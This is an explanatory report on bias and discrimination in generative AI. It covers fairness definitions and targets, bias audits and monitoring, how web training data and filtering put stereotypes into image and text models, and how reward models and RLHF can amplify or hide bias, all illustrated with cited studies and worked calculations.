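# Bias in generative AI and the duties to audit and monitor for discriminatory output

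## What counts as bias and discrimination in generative AI

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to an input, usually a written instruction called a prompt. Bias in generative AI is a systematic difference in how that output portrays or serves groups of people, such as women, older workers or an ethnic minority. Some of these differences are discrimination in the legal sense, but many are not. Researchers, lawyers and companies use "bias" to mean several different things, which causes much of the disagreement over whether a particular system is biased.

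### From training data to product

Developers build generative models in stages, starting with pre-training, which uses by far the most data. Text models train on web pages, books and computer code, and image models train on captioned pictures. A text model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers whenever the prediction is wrong. For a typical image model, the developer adds random noise to pictures and trains the model to remove it, using the captions as a guide. If the word "doctor" mostly accompanies pictures of men, leaning towards men reduces the error, so the model learns the pattern even though nobody wrote a rule that doctors are men.

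The developer then post-trains the model by giving it example answers, or by having people or another model rate competing answers, and adjusting it towards the preferred ones. This stage turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. A company then builds the model into a product, adding filters, standing instructions that users do not see, and sometimes a second model that rewrites the prompt. Bias can enter or change at any of these points.

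Responsibility for bias can fall on the provider or the deployer. The provider develops a model or system, or offers it under its own name. The deployer uses it in its own work, such as an employer that screens applicants with a hiring tool it has bought. The provider can change the model but seldom knows who the applicants are, while the deployer knows the job and the applicants but cannot see the training data. Lawmakers have to decide what each is responsible for. Article 4 of China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for instance, calls for measures to prevent discrimination at stages ranging from selecting training data to running the service.

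### Skewed counts, harmful portrayals and lost opportunities

The simplest kind of bias is statistical bias, a gap between a model's output and a stated reference. For *GLEaN*, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) generated more than 1,000 images with the prompt "a doctor" in Stable Diffusion XL, an openly downloadable image model from 2023. Their classifier labelled 90.7% of the images male. By comparison, men made up about 58% of the largest category of American physicians in 2025, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*.

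Image generators also misrepresented the gender balance among British doctors. Hartley and Fisher (2025), in *Seeing Is Believing?*, used two free tools to make 1,200 images of doctors in 30 specialties. Men made up 82% of the images, compared with 47% of recruits to specialist training in England. The direction of the error varied by specialty. Neither tool produced any images of female general practitioners, but the images overrepresented women among dermatologists.

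Judging whether a measured gap is unfair requires a standard of fairness. In *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey of research on image generators, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) use "bias" to mean the measured gap and "fairness" to mean the standard chosen to judge it. They complain that researchers often confuse the two.

Representational harm comes from the way output portrays a group. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, define stereotyping, demeaning and erasure as forms of it. For example, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, asked ChatGPT for reference letters about two 22-year-old students at the same university. Kelly's letter dwelt on teamwork and called her a "well-liked member" of the community, while Joseph's called him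 a "natural leader". Neither letter is insulting, and someone who read only one would probably notice nothing wrong. The harm comes from thousands of letters repeatedly describing women as warm and men as leaders.

That was a 2023 system, and the pattern does not show up everywhere today. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) reports on essays that a language model wrote from biographies. With a neutral prompt, the share of "agentic" sentences, which present someone as taking charge, was nearly equal, at 61.0% for men and 59.1% for women. A biased prompt sharply cut the share for women and left the share for men roughly unchanged. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) likewise reports no broad gender difference in agentic or warm vocabulary across CVs that language models wrote in German. Whether a system produces the stereotype in Kelly's letter therefore seems to depend on the model and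 the instructions.

Generative AI can also harm groups by leaving them out. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) distinguishes omitting a group entirely from depicting it with a dominant group's symbols. Smith and colleagues cite an image tool that returned a notice about its content policy when asked for a photo of a person with bipolar disorder.

Allocative harm occurs when a person loses a job, loan or other good because of a group trait. Suppose an employer uses a language model to score CVs, then interviews the top twenty applicants. If the model gives lower scores to CVs with Turkish surnames, some applicants lose interviews they would otherwise have had. Allocative harm and harmful portrayal can reinforce each other. Wan and colleagues cite earlier research in which gendered wording in human-written letters was associated with better results for male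 applicants to medical residencies. Until recently, allocative harm got most of the attention because the AI systems with serious consequences mostly made predictions about credit, hiring or housing. Systems that produce text and images for the public have made portrayal a much larger part of the problem.

### Different treatment and different results

Discrimination law in many countries distinguishes between what American lawyers call disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a legally protected characteristic, such as sex, ethnicity, age or disability. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The legal status of disparate impact in the United States is currently in dispute, but the concept is useful regardless of the outcome.

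A system can show disparate treatment without disparate impact, or the reverse. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and a screening tool rejects every CV with a career break longer than a year. Forty of the women and ten of the men have had such a break, so 60 women and 90 men pass. Changing the name on a woman's CV to a man's would not change the result. The tool does not treat anyone differently because of sex, but women pass at two-thirds the rate of men (an impact ratio of 0.67), which is disparate impact unless the employer can justify the rule.

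A second tool screens the same applicants. It ignores career breaks and checks for a licence that the job requires, which 60 of the women and 50 of the men hold. It passes all the licensed men but marks down ten licensed women because of their names, so 50 women and 50 men get through. This is disparate treatment even though the selection rates are equal, because those ten women would have passed with a man's name on their CVs. Detecting it requires a paired test, which compares the tool's outputs for inputs that differ only in a group signal such as a name.

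The hard part of assessing disparate impact is deciding whether a gap is justified, and the raw gap is little help with that. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) built 60,800 CVs from US population statistics and had eight models score them for five occupations. They then split the part of the gap that comes from the CV's contents into two portions. One comes from education and work experience, which an employer may be able to defend as relevant to the job, and the other from name and address, which mainly act as stand-ins for group membership. To separate the two, they estimated how scores would change if only the qualifications shifted to the other group's pattern, and then if only the names and addresses did. They found patterns of discrimination that the overall gap had masked. They acknowledge that deciding what belongs in each portion takes judgement. A career break, for example,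 could plausibly go in either.

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) explains why deleting protected characteristics from the data fails as a remedy for bias in large language models (LLMs), the text models behind chatbots. A bank can drop the gender column from a table, but ordinary prose refers to gender, age and origin in nearly every paragraph, and a model trained on it can often infer an author's traits from writing that never mentions them.

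### Why open-ended output is hard to judge

An employer that screens applicants with a yes/no classifier can count how many people in each group passed and later check whether those it hired did the job well. But a generated reference letter or picture has no single correct answer to check it against. One image of a male doctor is not a mistake, and any bias would show only across many images.

Even counting the men and women in generated images takes interpretation. The people depicted are not real, so they have no gender identity. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) argues that only perceived gender can be measured. Counts also miss how people are portrayed. Hartley and Fisher noticed that the women in their images tended to have make-up, jewellery and prominent lips, which a tally of men and women would not capture.

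Then someone has to choose what the count should be. "Fair" may mean matching the population, matching the people who now do the job, or portraying groups equally. For 100 images of American nurses, these give quite different targets:

| Meaning of "fair" | Women | Hispanic nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Match the population | 51 | 20 |
| Match the present workforce | 87 | 10 |
| Portray groups equally | 50 | 25, if four ethnic groups share the images |

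The workforce row uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2025 figures for registered nurses. The population row's figure for women, 50.8% of the US population, comes from Gandhi, Jung and colleagues (2026), *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists*. Its Hispanic figure is a stand-in, the Hispanic share of all workers outside agriculture, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent distribution of employed people in nonagricultural industries*. For gender, the population and equal-portrayal targets are nearly equal. For ethnicity, all three targets differ, and the equal-portrayal target depends on how many groups one recognises. With only "Hispanic" and "not Hispanic", it would be 50%.

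Ding and colleagues' images for "a nurse" were 94.6% female, which is about 7 percentage points above women's share of the nursing workforce and nearly 45 points above equal portrayal. The size of the bias therefore depends on the benchmark, and further measurement can't settle which benchmark is right.

Each target has a drawback. Matching the workforce reproduces the effects of whatever kept men out of nursing. Equal portrayal misinforms a reader who wants to know what the profession looks like now, and it can cause serious errors when the prompt already determines who should appear. In February 2024, Google's Gemini drew public criticism for diversifying the soldiers and political figures in historical scenes. Matching the population requires choosing a country. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the choice of target should depend on how the images will be used. In their AI images, 69%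 of ophthalmologists were male, compared with 71–73% in the North American profession, so the images were slightly inaccurate but slightly closer to parity than the profession is. That difference is a defect if the images are meant to show the profession as it is, but arguably not if they are for a leaflet meant to encourage applicants.

Even with the workforce as the reference, the result depends on which part of the workforce is used. In *Generative AI in Medicine*, a study of 1,900 generated photos of doctors, women were significantly underrepresented in 6 of 19 specialties compared with practising physicians, and in 12 compared with doctors still in training. A pass-or-fail test also needs a limit on how far results may fall from the target. Smith and colleagues found that researchers commonly name an ideal and measure the distance to it without saying how much distance is acceptable.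 *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) makes whoever designs the test responsible for justifying that threshold for the particular context.

### Can a general-purpose model be fair?

Fairness criteria conflict even in narrow tasks. In the earlier example of 60 licensed women and 50 licensed men, a screening tool that makes no errors passes exactly those people, so women pass at a higher rate. To equalise the rates, the employer must reject licensed women, pass unlicensed men, or both, and the tool then makes different errors for each sex. It cannot have both equal selection rates and equal error rates unless it selects people at random.

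Anthis and colleagues make the stronger claim that a general-purpose language model cannot be fair across all its uses, even by a single demanding criterion, mainly because those uses have incompatible requirements. A lender should not use an applicant's gender, but a doctor asking about treatment may need an answer that accounts for the patient's sex and whether she is pregnant. Someone drafting an email about a workplace dispute may need the model to distinguish the men from the women involved. Removing that information to suit the lender would make the other answers worse. There are too many combinations of use, population and protected characteristic for any realistic effort to cover. Fairness also fails to "compose", meaning that two components that each pass a test can produce unfair results once a company joins them, as when a chatbot writes the prompts for an image model.

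Anthis and colleagues say that they did not develop this argument mathematically, and they allow that a new framework might get around it. Still, it seems strong enough to refute any blanket claim that a general-purpose model "is fair" or "is free of bias". It is much weaker against narrower claims, as they also conclude, and they recommend evaluation tied to a specific use and a specific harm. For example, an evaluator can determine whether one tool, screening applicants for one job, passes women and men at similar rates.

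Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, show how this works for images. The user declares a target, the system generates images to fit it, and an error score adds up the squared gaps between the target shares and the observed ones. They worked with skin tone, but the same score for the nurse images is about 0.01 if the target is the makeup of the workforce and 0.40 if it is equal portrayal. Nizam and Davis claim only that other people can see the target and argue with it, not that the target is right or that the system is free of bias.

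If fairness can be tested only in use, a provider cannot fully meet its duty before release, and much of the testing falls to deployers, who know least about why the model behaves as it does. Anthis and colleagues therefore want companies to share information on how people use their models and how the models respond.

### Audits and monitoring

A bias audit is a documented measurement of a system's output against a stated standard of fairness at a given date. Monitoring is repeated or continuous checking while the system is in use. Even a careful, correct audit can go out of date, because providers replace models and users change what they ask for. Hartley and Fisher, who generated their images over one month in winter 2024–25, warn that updates to the tools could change the result.

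Updating a model does not reliably reduce bias. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used the same prompts for 20 occupations to generate 2,000 images with each of four successive versions of Stable Diffusion. The share of men went from 77.0% to 77.3%, rose to 81.0%, and then fell to 70.1%. An auditor who approved the second version would have been wrong to assume that the third was at least as balanced. The fourth version had the lowest share of men overall, but 98% of its pilots were male, up from 80–88% in the earlier versions.

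## How training data put bias into a model

All four versions of Stable Diffusion produced mostly men, which suggests a shared cause. The obvious candidate is their pre-training data. Bias can enter when developers collect such data and when they clean it, and the model then learns from what is left.

### Who is in the data

Most developers start from a crawl of the open web, usually one that overlaps with Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. They rarely try to collect a representative sample of humanity. An active minority of users writes most of what is online. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), that minority leans towards Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations.

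*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) reports the apparent gender and ethnicity of people in LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million captioned web images that developers have used to train image models. Software found almost 200 million people who were large enough in the images to classify, and labelled 42% of them men and 35% women. About 28% appeared White, roughly four times the share of the next-largest group, Black people. The software found no clear sign of ethnicity for more than half. The labels are rough, and two human annotators agreed with each other about ethnicity only slightly more often than they agreed with the software.

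The captions also add bias. Girrbach and colleagues selected the images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words. Men's share of the people in those images was 57% higher than in the whole dataset. The share of people who looked Black was 51% higher, and the share who looked Middle Eastern was about three times as high. White and East Asian people each appeared 22% less often than expected.

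In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) measured how often African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many African Americans speak, appears in openly available training text. In all but one of the corpora they examined, a classifier found it in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents. These figures are probably too high. Three native speakers read a sample of the texts the classifier had identified in C4, a widely used web corpus, and found features of the language in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

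The annotators thought that 51% of the texts containing features of African American Language were unlikely to be the work of a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the style on social media. About 12% of the C4 documents that the classifier picked out overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics, which are a poor guide to how people talk to a doctor or a bank. A model trained on this material therefore learns from very little African American Language, and much of it is imitation or performance.

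### What filters take out

Raw web text is full of spam, duplicates and abuse, so developers filter it. A common method uses a small language model to score each document by how predictable it is, then discards the least predictable ones. This keeps documents that resemble the small model's training data. If that model was trained on Wikipedia, a forum post in dialect can score as badly as gibberish. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* describes a similar loss in languages with little text online, which software often fails to identify.

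Deas and colleagues ran 16 automated filters on web documents, and 13 were more likely to remove text in African American Language than text in mainstream White English. The most strictly filtered corpus they examined, FineWeb-Edu, keeps only text that a classifier rates as educational. African American Language appeared in 0.0009% of its documents, the lowest share of any corpus in the study.

Developers still have a good reason to filter. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that German models trained on several passes over a small, strictly filtered dataset consistently outperformed those trained on one pass over a larger, less strictly filtered one. Filters can also be adapted to the language. A limit on word length that suits English could remove a lot of ordinary German text. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual corpus, tuned some thresholds to each language, such as average word length,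 and kept others fixed, such as a minimum of 50 words per document.

Filters aimed at harmful content have a different effect on who remains. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to samples of Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of named people disappeared. They compared Western people with "post-colonial" people, meaning those from formerly colonised countries and ethnic minorities in the West. Four of the filters show the pattern:

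| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of banned words | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier (FastText) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word list matched mostly sexual terms. Across all the filters aimed at harm, the Western women whose mentions they removed were most often pornographic actors. Developers may want to remove such text, but doing so also removes proportionally more women. The two similarity filters, which developers use to select for quality, removed more men but were poor at removing harmful text. The Reddit-based filter kept 69% of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged.

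These differences are small next to the imbalance in the unfiltered samples, which mentioned nearly four Western men for every Western woman. The true ratio is probably less extreme, because Stranisci and Hardmeier identified people through Wikipedia and related databases, which list more men. They also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers now tend to publish less about their filters than they did a few years ago, which makes this kind of check impossible for most commercial models.

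### The DALL·E 2 case

In 2022, OpenAI found that filtering its training data had made an image generator more biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company trained classifiers to find sexual and violent pictures and set them to catch nearly all of them, even though this meant many false alarms. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed pictures were neither sexual nor violent. To test the effect, OpenAI trained one copy of GLIDE, an earlier generator, on the full data and another on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the copy trained on the full data produced more images of men than of women, while the copy trained on the filtered data produced almost only men.

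Filtering cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and the frequency of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that web pictures show women in sexualised settings more often than men, and that its classifiers might also be biased. But these cuts look too small to explain the results for CEOs. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have fallen from 50% of their combined uses to about 48%. Either the losses fell mainly on particular kinds of picture or training exaggerated them, and a word count over the whole dataset would not show either effect.

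OpenAI's remedy was reweighting, which makes some examples count for more during training. Suppose a dataset has 100 photos of cats and 100 of dogs, and a filter removes 50 cats and 75 dogs. Counting each of the 25 remaining dogs twice restores the balance. For real pictures, OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate whether a picture came from the filtered or the unfiltered set. If the classifier estimated an 80% probability that a picture came from the unfiltered set, the picture got a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Reweighting returned the frequencies of both words to within about 1% of their original levels, and the retrained model behaved much more like the one trained on unfiltered data.

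That corrected only the bias the filter had added. The unfiltered model also produced mostly male CEOs, and OpenAI said that fixing the original data was beyond the scope of the work. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a diversity step that OpenAI later added to the product itself. For the next model, OpenAI loosened the broad filters and relied more on narrow ones, partly to reduce the bias against generating women, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

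### How word counts become associations

A text model comes to link "nurse" with "she" much as an image model links "doctor" with men, from how often the two appear together. Researchers often measure such links with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v)) ]

Here P(u) and P(v) are the probabilities of finding each word in a passage, and P(u, v) is the probability of finding both. A PMI of zero means that the words appear together exactly as often as chance predicts. Take an invented corpus of one million passages, of which 1,000 contain "nurse":

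| Word | Passages with the word | Expected with "nurse" | Actual with "nurse" | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 200,000 | 200 | 600 | 3 | 1.58 |
| he | 300,000 | 300 | 150 | 0.5 | −1.00 |

The difference in PMI is 2.58, which means that "she" is linked to "nurse" six times as strongly as "he" is, after allowing for how common each pronoun is. The ratio of the raw counts, 600 to 150, is only four.

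Counts like these predict a good deal of what models do. For more than 2,000 words such as "sailor" and "client", Girrbach and colleagues calculated the share of women in LAION-400M images with that word in the caption. They then generated 100 pictures per word with two early versions of Stable Diffusion. In a linear fit, the share of women in the LAION-400M images explained about 64% of the variation between words in the share of women in the generated pictures. That is a strong relationship, particularly since Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of a larger sister dataset rather than LAION-400M itself. The same analysis for ethnicity was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not White.

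*How far can bias go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) found a strong correlation between the gender balance of occupations in Dolma, an open text corpus, and in the output of OLMo 7B, a model trained on it. Women's share of every occupation was even lower in the model's output than in the corpus.

Auditing a dataset by counting gendered words sometimes gives a very misleading picture of the bias a model will learn from it. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) studied OLMo 3, whose developers released the roughly 2.1 million example answers they used after pre-training. Female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7%, and most of the 15 occupations in the study appeared mainly with men. Yet training on these examples more than doubled the odds that the model would describe a worker of unstated gender as a woman.

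### Following bias through training

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of how bias develops. It covers over 780 checkpoints, the snapshots that developers save as training proceeds, mainly from two families of open models, OLMo 2 and Pythia. Its two main tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, consist of matched pairs of sentences. For example, one sentence describes Italy as full of lazy people, and the other replaces "lazy" with "diligent". The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after adjusting for length. A score of 50% is supposed to mean no preference.

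OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, started at 46.1% on CrowS-Pairs and finished pre-training at 59.7%. Most of that rise came in the first 10,000 steps, about half a percent of pre-training, which brought the score to 54.9%. By step 130,000, about 6.8% of the way through, it was 58.1%. After all the later training, the score was still 59.7%.

The model's general language ability improved over the same period. Yahia and colleagues think the model learns stereotypes the same way it learns the rest of the language, by learning which words go together. This alone is weak evidence, because two curves that both rise early will correlate whatever the reason. Their test with PMI provides stronger evidence. For each pair of sentences, they took the group word's PMI with the stereotyped term and subtracted its PMI with the alternative term, counting words that appeared within 40 words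 of each other. They then compared this difference with the model's preference, adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. There was no correlation before training, but from step 2,000 onwards it was consistently positive in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B. They did not change the counts and retrain the models, so the result does not show that the word associations caused the preference.

Chance also affects how biased a model appears. Ten Pythia models had the same design and training data but different random seeds, which set the starting values and the order of the data. Their final CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%. On the pairs about physical appearance, they ranged from 45.8% to 65.3%. There are only 72 such pairs, so the gap amounts to 14 pairs, but someone who tested a single model could have got a score at either end of that range.

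Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 models that differed only in their data recipe. Changing the recipe had no consistent effect:

| Change to the data | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Reddit from Dolma | 56.2% → 56.3% | 61.0% → 60.4% |
| Remove Flan, a set of example tasks, from Dolma | 56.2% → 55.3% | 61.0% → 61.4% |
| Keep the "best" 10% of the Falcon and Common Crawl mix | 56.1% → 59.8% | 61.7% → 63.7% |
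| Keep the "best" 10% of the DCLM corpus | 59.2% → 57.3% | 61.9% → 62.9% |
| Keep the most "educational" 3% of the DCLM corpus | 59.2% → 52.0% | 61.9% → 60.0% |

The total scores don't show that some scores moved in opposite directions. Removing Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but moved the race scores in a different direction on each. Mixing corpora had equally unpredictable effects. A blend of three-quarters DCLM and one-quarter Dolma scored 63.5% on StereoSet, higher than either corpus alone.

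Most of these numbers support only weak conclusions, because each score has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way and each recipe had only one training run. On CrowS-Pairs, the standard deviation was 1.8 points across the recipes and 1.2 points across the ten seeds, so a fair part of the variation between recipes could be chance. The "educational" 3% is the exception. Its score dropped seven points on CrowS-Pairs, well outside the margin of error, though StereoSet showed no such drop. But that filter uses the FineWeb-Edu classifier, and FineWeb-Edu is the corpus with almost no African American Language. A developer who used this filter could lower the model's stereotype score while making the model work worse for some of the people who are stereotyped.

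### Does later training change the source?

To see whether later training rewires these associations, Yahia and colleagues used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal calculation from one run into another. They ran each sentence normally, then ran it again with random noise added to the group word ("Italy"), which usually weakens the preference for the stereotype. In a third run they kept the noise but copied back one internal state from the normal run. If the preference returns, that state helps to produce it. The measure is:

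share recovered = (restored − noisy) / (normal − noisy)

Before post-training, OLMo 2 1B's preference on gender sentences was 0.241 without noise and 0.145 with it, measured as a difference in average log-probability. Restoring the state at the group word in the first layer recovered 70% of the loss, raising the preference to about 0.21.

They did this for small OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models before and after post-training, and the same places in the network mattered each time. They also copied states between the two versions of each model, in both directions. States from the other version worked almost exactly as well as the model's own. At the group word in the first layer, the share recovered differed by at most 0.024. The strength of the preferences changed modestly, rising in some cases and falling in others. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and fell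 by 9% in Llama 3.2, although the fall is within the margin of error.

The same figures show a weakness in the test. With noise over the group word, OLMo 2 kept 60% of its gender preference. Unless the noise left the word partly readable, much of what the benchmark counts as a stereotype about a group comes from the rest of the sentence, perhaps because the stereotyped word is more common. Before training, when the model had learned nothing about religion or gender, it favoured the stereotyped sentence in 21% of the religion pairs and 57% of the gender pairs. A score of 50% is therefore not a reliable baseline for an unbiased model, and changes in a score are more informative than its level.

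Model size is another limit. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems probably have, and the patching used models of 1 to 1.5 billion. The main tests also measured the probability of prewritten English sentences, which may be a poor guide to the reference letters or CV scores that a finished assistant produces.

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pre-training. They make a good case that models learn stereotypes at this stage. The evidence that developers know how to prevent this is much weaker, because none of the 25 recipes deliberately changed how groups appear in the training text.

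### Would representative data fix it?

The usual proposal is to make the training data "representative", most simply by rebalancing it, which means adding or removing examples until each group reaches a target share. But equal totals don't remove stereotypes. In LAION-400M, counting every picture of a woman 1.2 times would make up for the gap between 42% and 35%. If 1,000 of the pictures showed nurses, 900 of them women, the women would then count as 1,080 and the men still as 100. The nurses would go from 90% to 91.5% female, which slightly strengthens the stereotype.

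To avoid this, a developer would have to balance each occupation separately. Girrbach and colleagues worked with 14 combinations of gender and ethnicity and, in their longer word list, 2,261 words common enough to analyse. That makes more than 31,000 cells to fill, many of which would be nearly empty. Reweighting has the same problem, because it can only multiply existing examples. Giving a handful of African American Language documents a weight of 1,000 would mostly teach the model those song lyrics and advertisements.

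In counterfactual augmentation, the developer creates the missing examples by adding a copy of every passage with the group words swapped. A corpus containing "the nurse said she was tired" would then also contain "the nurse said he was tired". In the invented corpus above, "nurse" would appear with each pronoun in 750 passages and each pronoun would appear in 500,000 passages overall, so the difference in PMI would be zero.

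The method has gaps. Swapping produces false sentences about pregnancy or real historical figures. It works for "he" and "she", but age, disability and dialect have no simple list of words to swap. It also misses indirect links. If "nurse" often appears near "gentle", and "gentle" near "she" in passages that a word list fails to swap, some of the association between "nurse" and "she" can survive. Girrbach and colleagues name such links as one likely source of the bias that their straight line did not predict. Yahia and colleagues did not include augmentation among their recipes, so their results don't show how well it would work.

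Filtering out offensive text can reduce the abuse a model learns, but it also causes the losses described above. It does little about stereotypes in polite writing, because a toxicity filter would not flag, for example, a reference letter that calls a woman warm.

All of these methods need a target, and the word "representative" does not specify one. The data could match the world's population, the population of the country where the product is sold, or the people who will use it. A corpus that matched the world's population would contain far less English than today's, and would probably serve an American hospital worse. The same choice arises for pictures of nurses, but here the developer has to make it before knowing what the model will be used for. A legal duty to use representative data does not settle the choice unless it names the population.

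Members of a group may not want models trained on more of its data. Deas and colleagues cite research in which African American users preferred chatbots that reply in mainstream English, although they also need to be understood when they write in their own variety. Collecting more of their speech without consent would carry privacy risks. It is also unclear who should decide which texts are suitable. The three annotators in *Data Caricatures* were all native speakers with training in linguistics, and they showed essentially no agreement on which texts reinforced stereotypes. Deas and colleagues recommend that developers building models for fields such as medicine and law, where speakers of African American Language already get worse treatment, check that their sources and filters keep enough of the language and involve its speakers in choosing the texts.

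## How later training hides, reduces or reverses bias

Rebuilding a training corpus is slow and expensive, so developers usually try to correct bias in post-training. This can remove a stereotype from a model's answers, but it can also add a new one or hide the old one from ordinary tests.

### How ratings become rewards

The developer usually starts with example answers, which are good replies to thousands of requests, written by people or another model. The model learns to predict these replies, just as it earlier learned to predict web text. If every reply to a request for an ethnic joke is a polite refusal, the model learns to refuse. It also picks up patterns nobody meant to teach, as OLMo 3 did when its example answers made it more likely to describe workers as women.

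Then the developer shows raters two answers to the same request and asks which is better. Raters can't judge every answer the assistant will give, so the developer uses their choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score any answer. The assistant then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

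Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(A) − r(B)])

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores, and equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen. Suppose raters compare two equally good reference letters for a female student, one praising her warmth and the other her leadership. Half the raters have no preference and split evenly. The other half choose the "warm" letter 70% of the time, so it wins 60% of all comparisons. To fit that result, the reward model must score the "warm" letter higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. If the second group had also split evenly, the difference would be zero.

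Reinforcement learning can turn this mild leaning into a strong one. Developers normally penalise the assistant for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, and a number called β sets the strength of the penalty. In theory, the best the assistant can do is:

new odds = old odds × e^(score difference / β)

If the assistant wrote the two letters equally often before this training, then with β = 1 it would write the warm one 60% of the time, the same rate at which the raters chose it. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, that would rise to 98%. A real training run may stop well short of 98%, but it shifts the rate in the same direction.

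### Whose judgements the scores contain

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, analysed two sets of ratings and found that inconsistent raters leaned in particular directions, so their inconsistencies didn't simply cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

Outsiders can rarely check who the raters were, because most reward datasets come with little information about them (*Rejected Dialects*, 2025). That study also tested reward models on African American Language. According to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), the models' accuracy fell by 4% on average, and they often scored texts in the dialect lower, which steers an assistant towards mainstream English.

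Recruiting a representative panel would not fully solve this. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that a reward model may fail to reflect the diversity of its raters. A single score can't show disagreement, so if 70% of raters like a joke about an ethnic group and the 30% who belong to that group do not, the joke gets the higher score. Whether the panel should be representative at all depends on what the ratings are for. If raters are only applying the developer's standards at scale, their backgrounds matter only where they lead to mistakes, but if the ratings are meant to give the public some authority over the model, leaving a group out is unfair in itself.

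The resulting reward models have uneven biases. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that they matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and could systematically reward harmful stereotypes. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), leading open reward models avoid racial and religious stereotypes but favour gender and occupational ones. These tendencies partly cancel out in a total score, and a high rank on the standard reward-model benchmark did not predict less gender or occupational bias. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) also reports gender and ethnicity biases in the human preference data used for image reward models.

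Paired tests can check a reward model for bias. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) puts "I am a woman." or "I am a man." in front of the same answer. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) changes the user's prompt and keeps the answer identical. The answer scored about 0.24 higher, on the reward model's own scale, when the prompt indicated a white or male person.

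The average gap of 0.24 does no harm under GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt. If two answers score 1.00 and 1.50 for a woman, and 1.24 and 1.74 for a man, the better one leads by 0.50 in both cases. But the reward model also gave a bonus to answers tailored to the version of the prompt it was scoring. This bonus does affect the comparison, and it trains the assistant to answer men and women differently. An auditor who looked only at the average gap would have missed it.

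### Overt and covert bias

Post-training seems to work better on overt bias, which appears when a text names the group, than on covert bias, which appears when the text only hints at the group, for example through dialect. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models without post-training favoured their "own" group and disparaged others, but only some of the post-trained models did.

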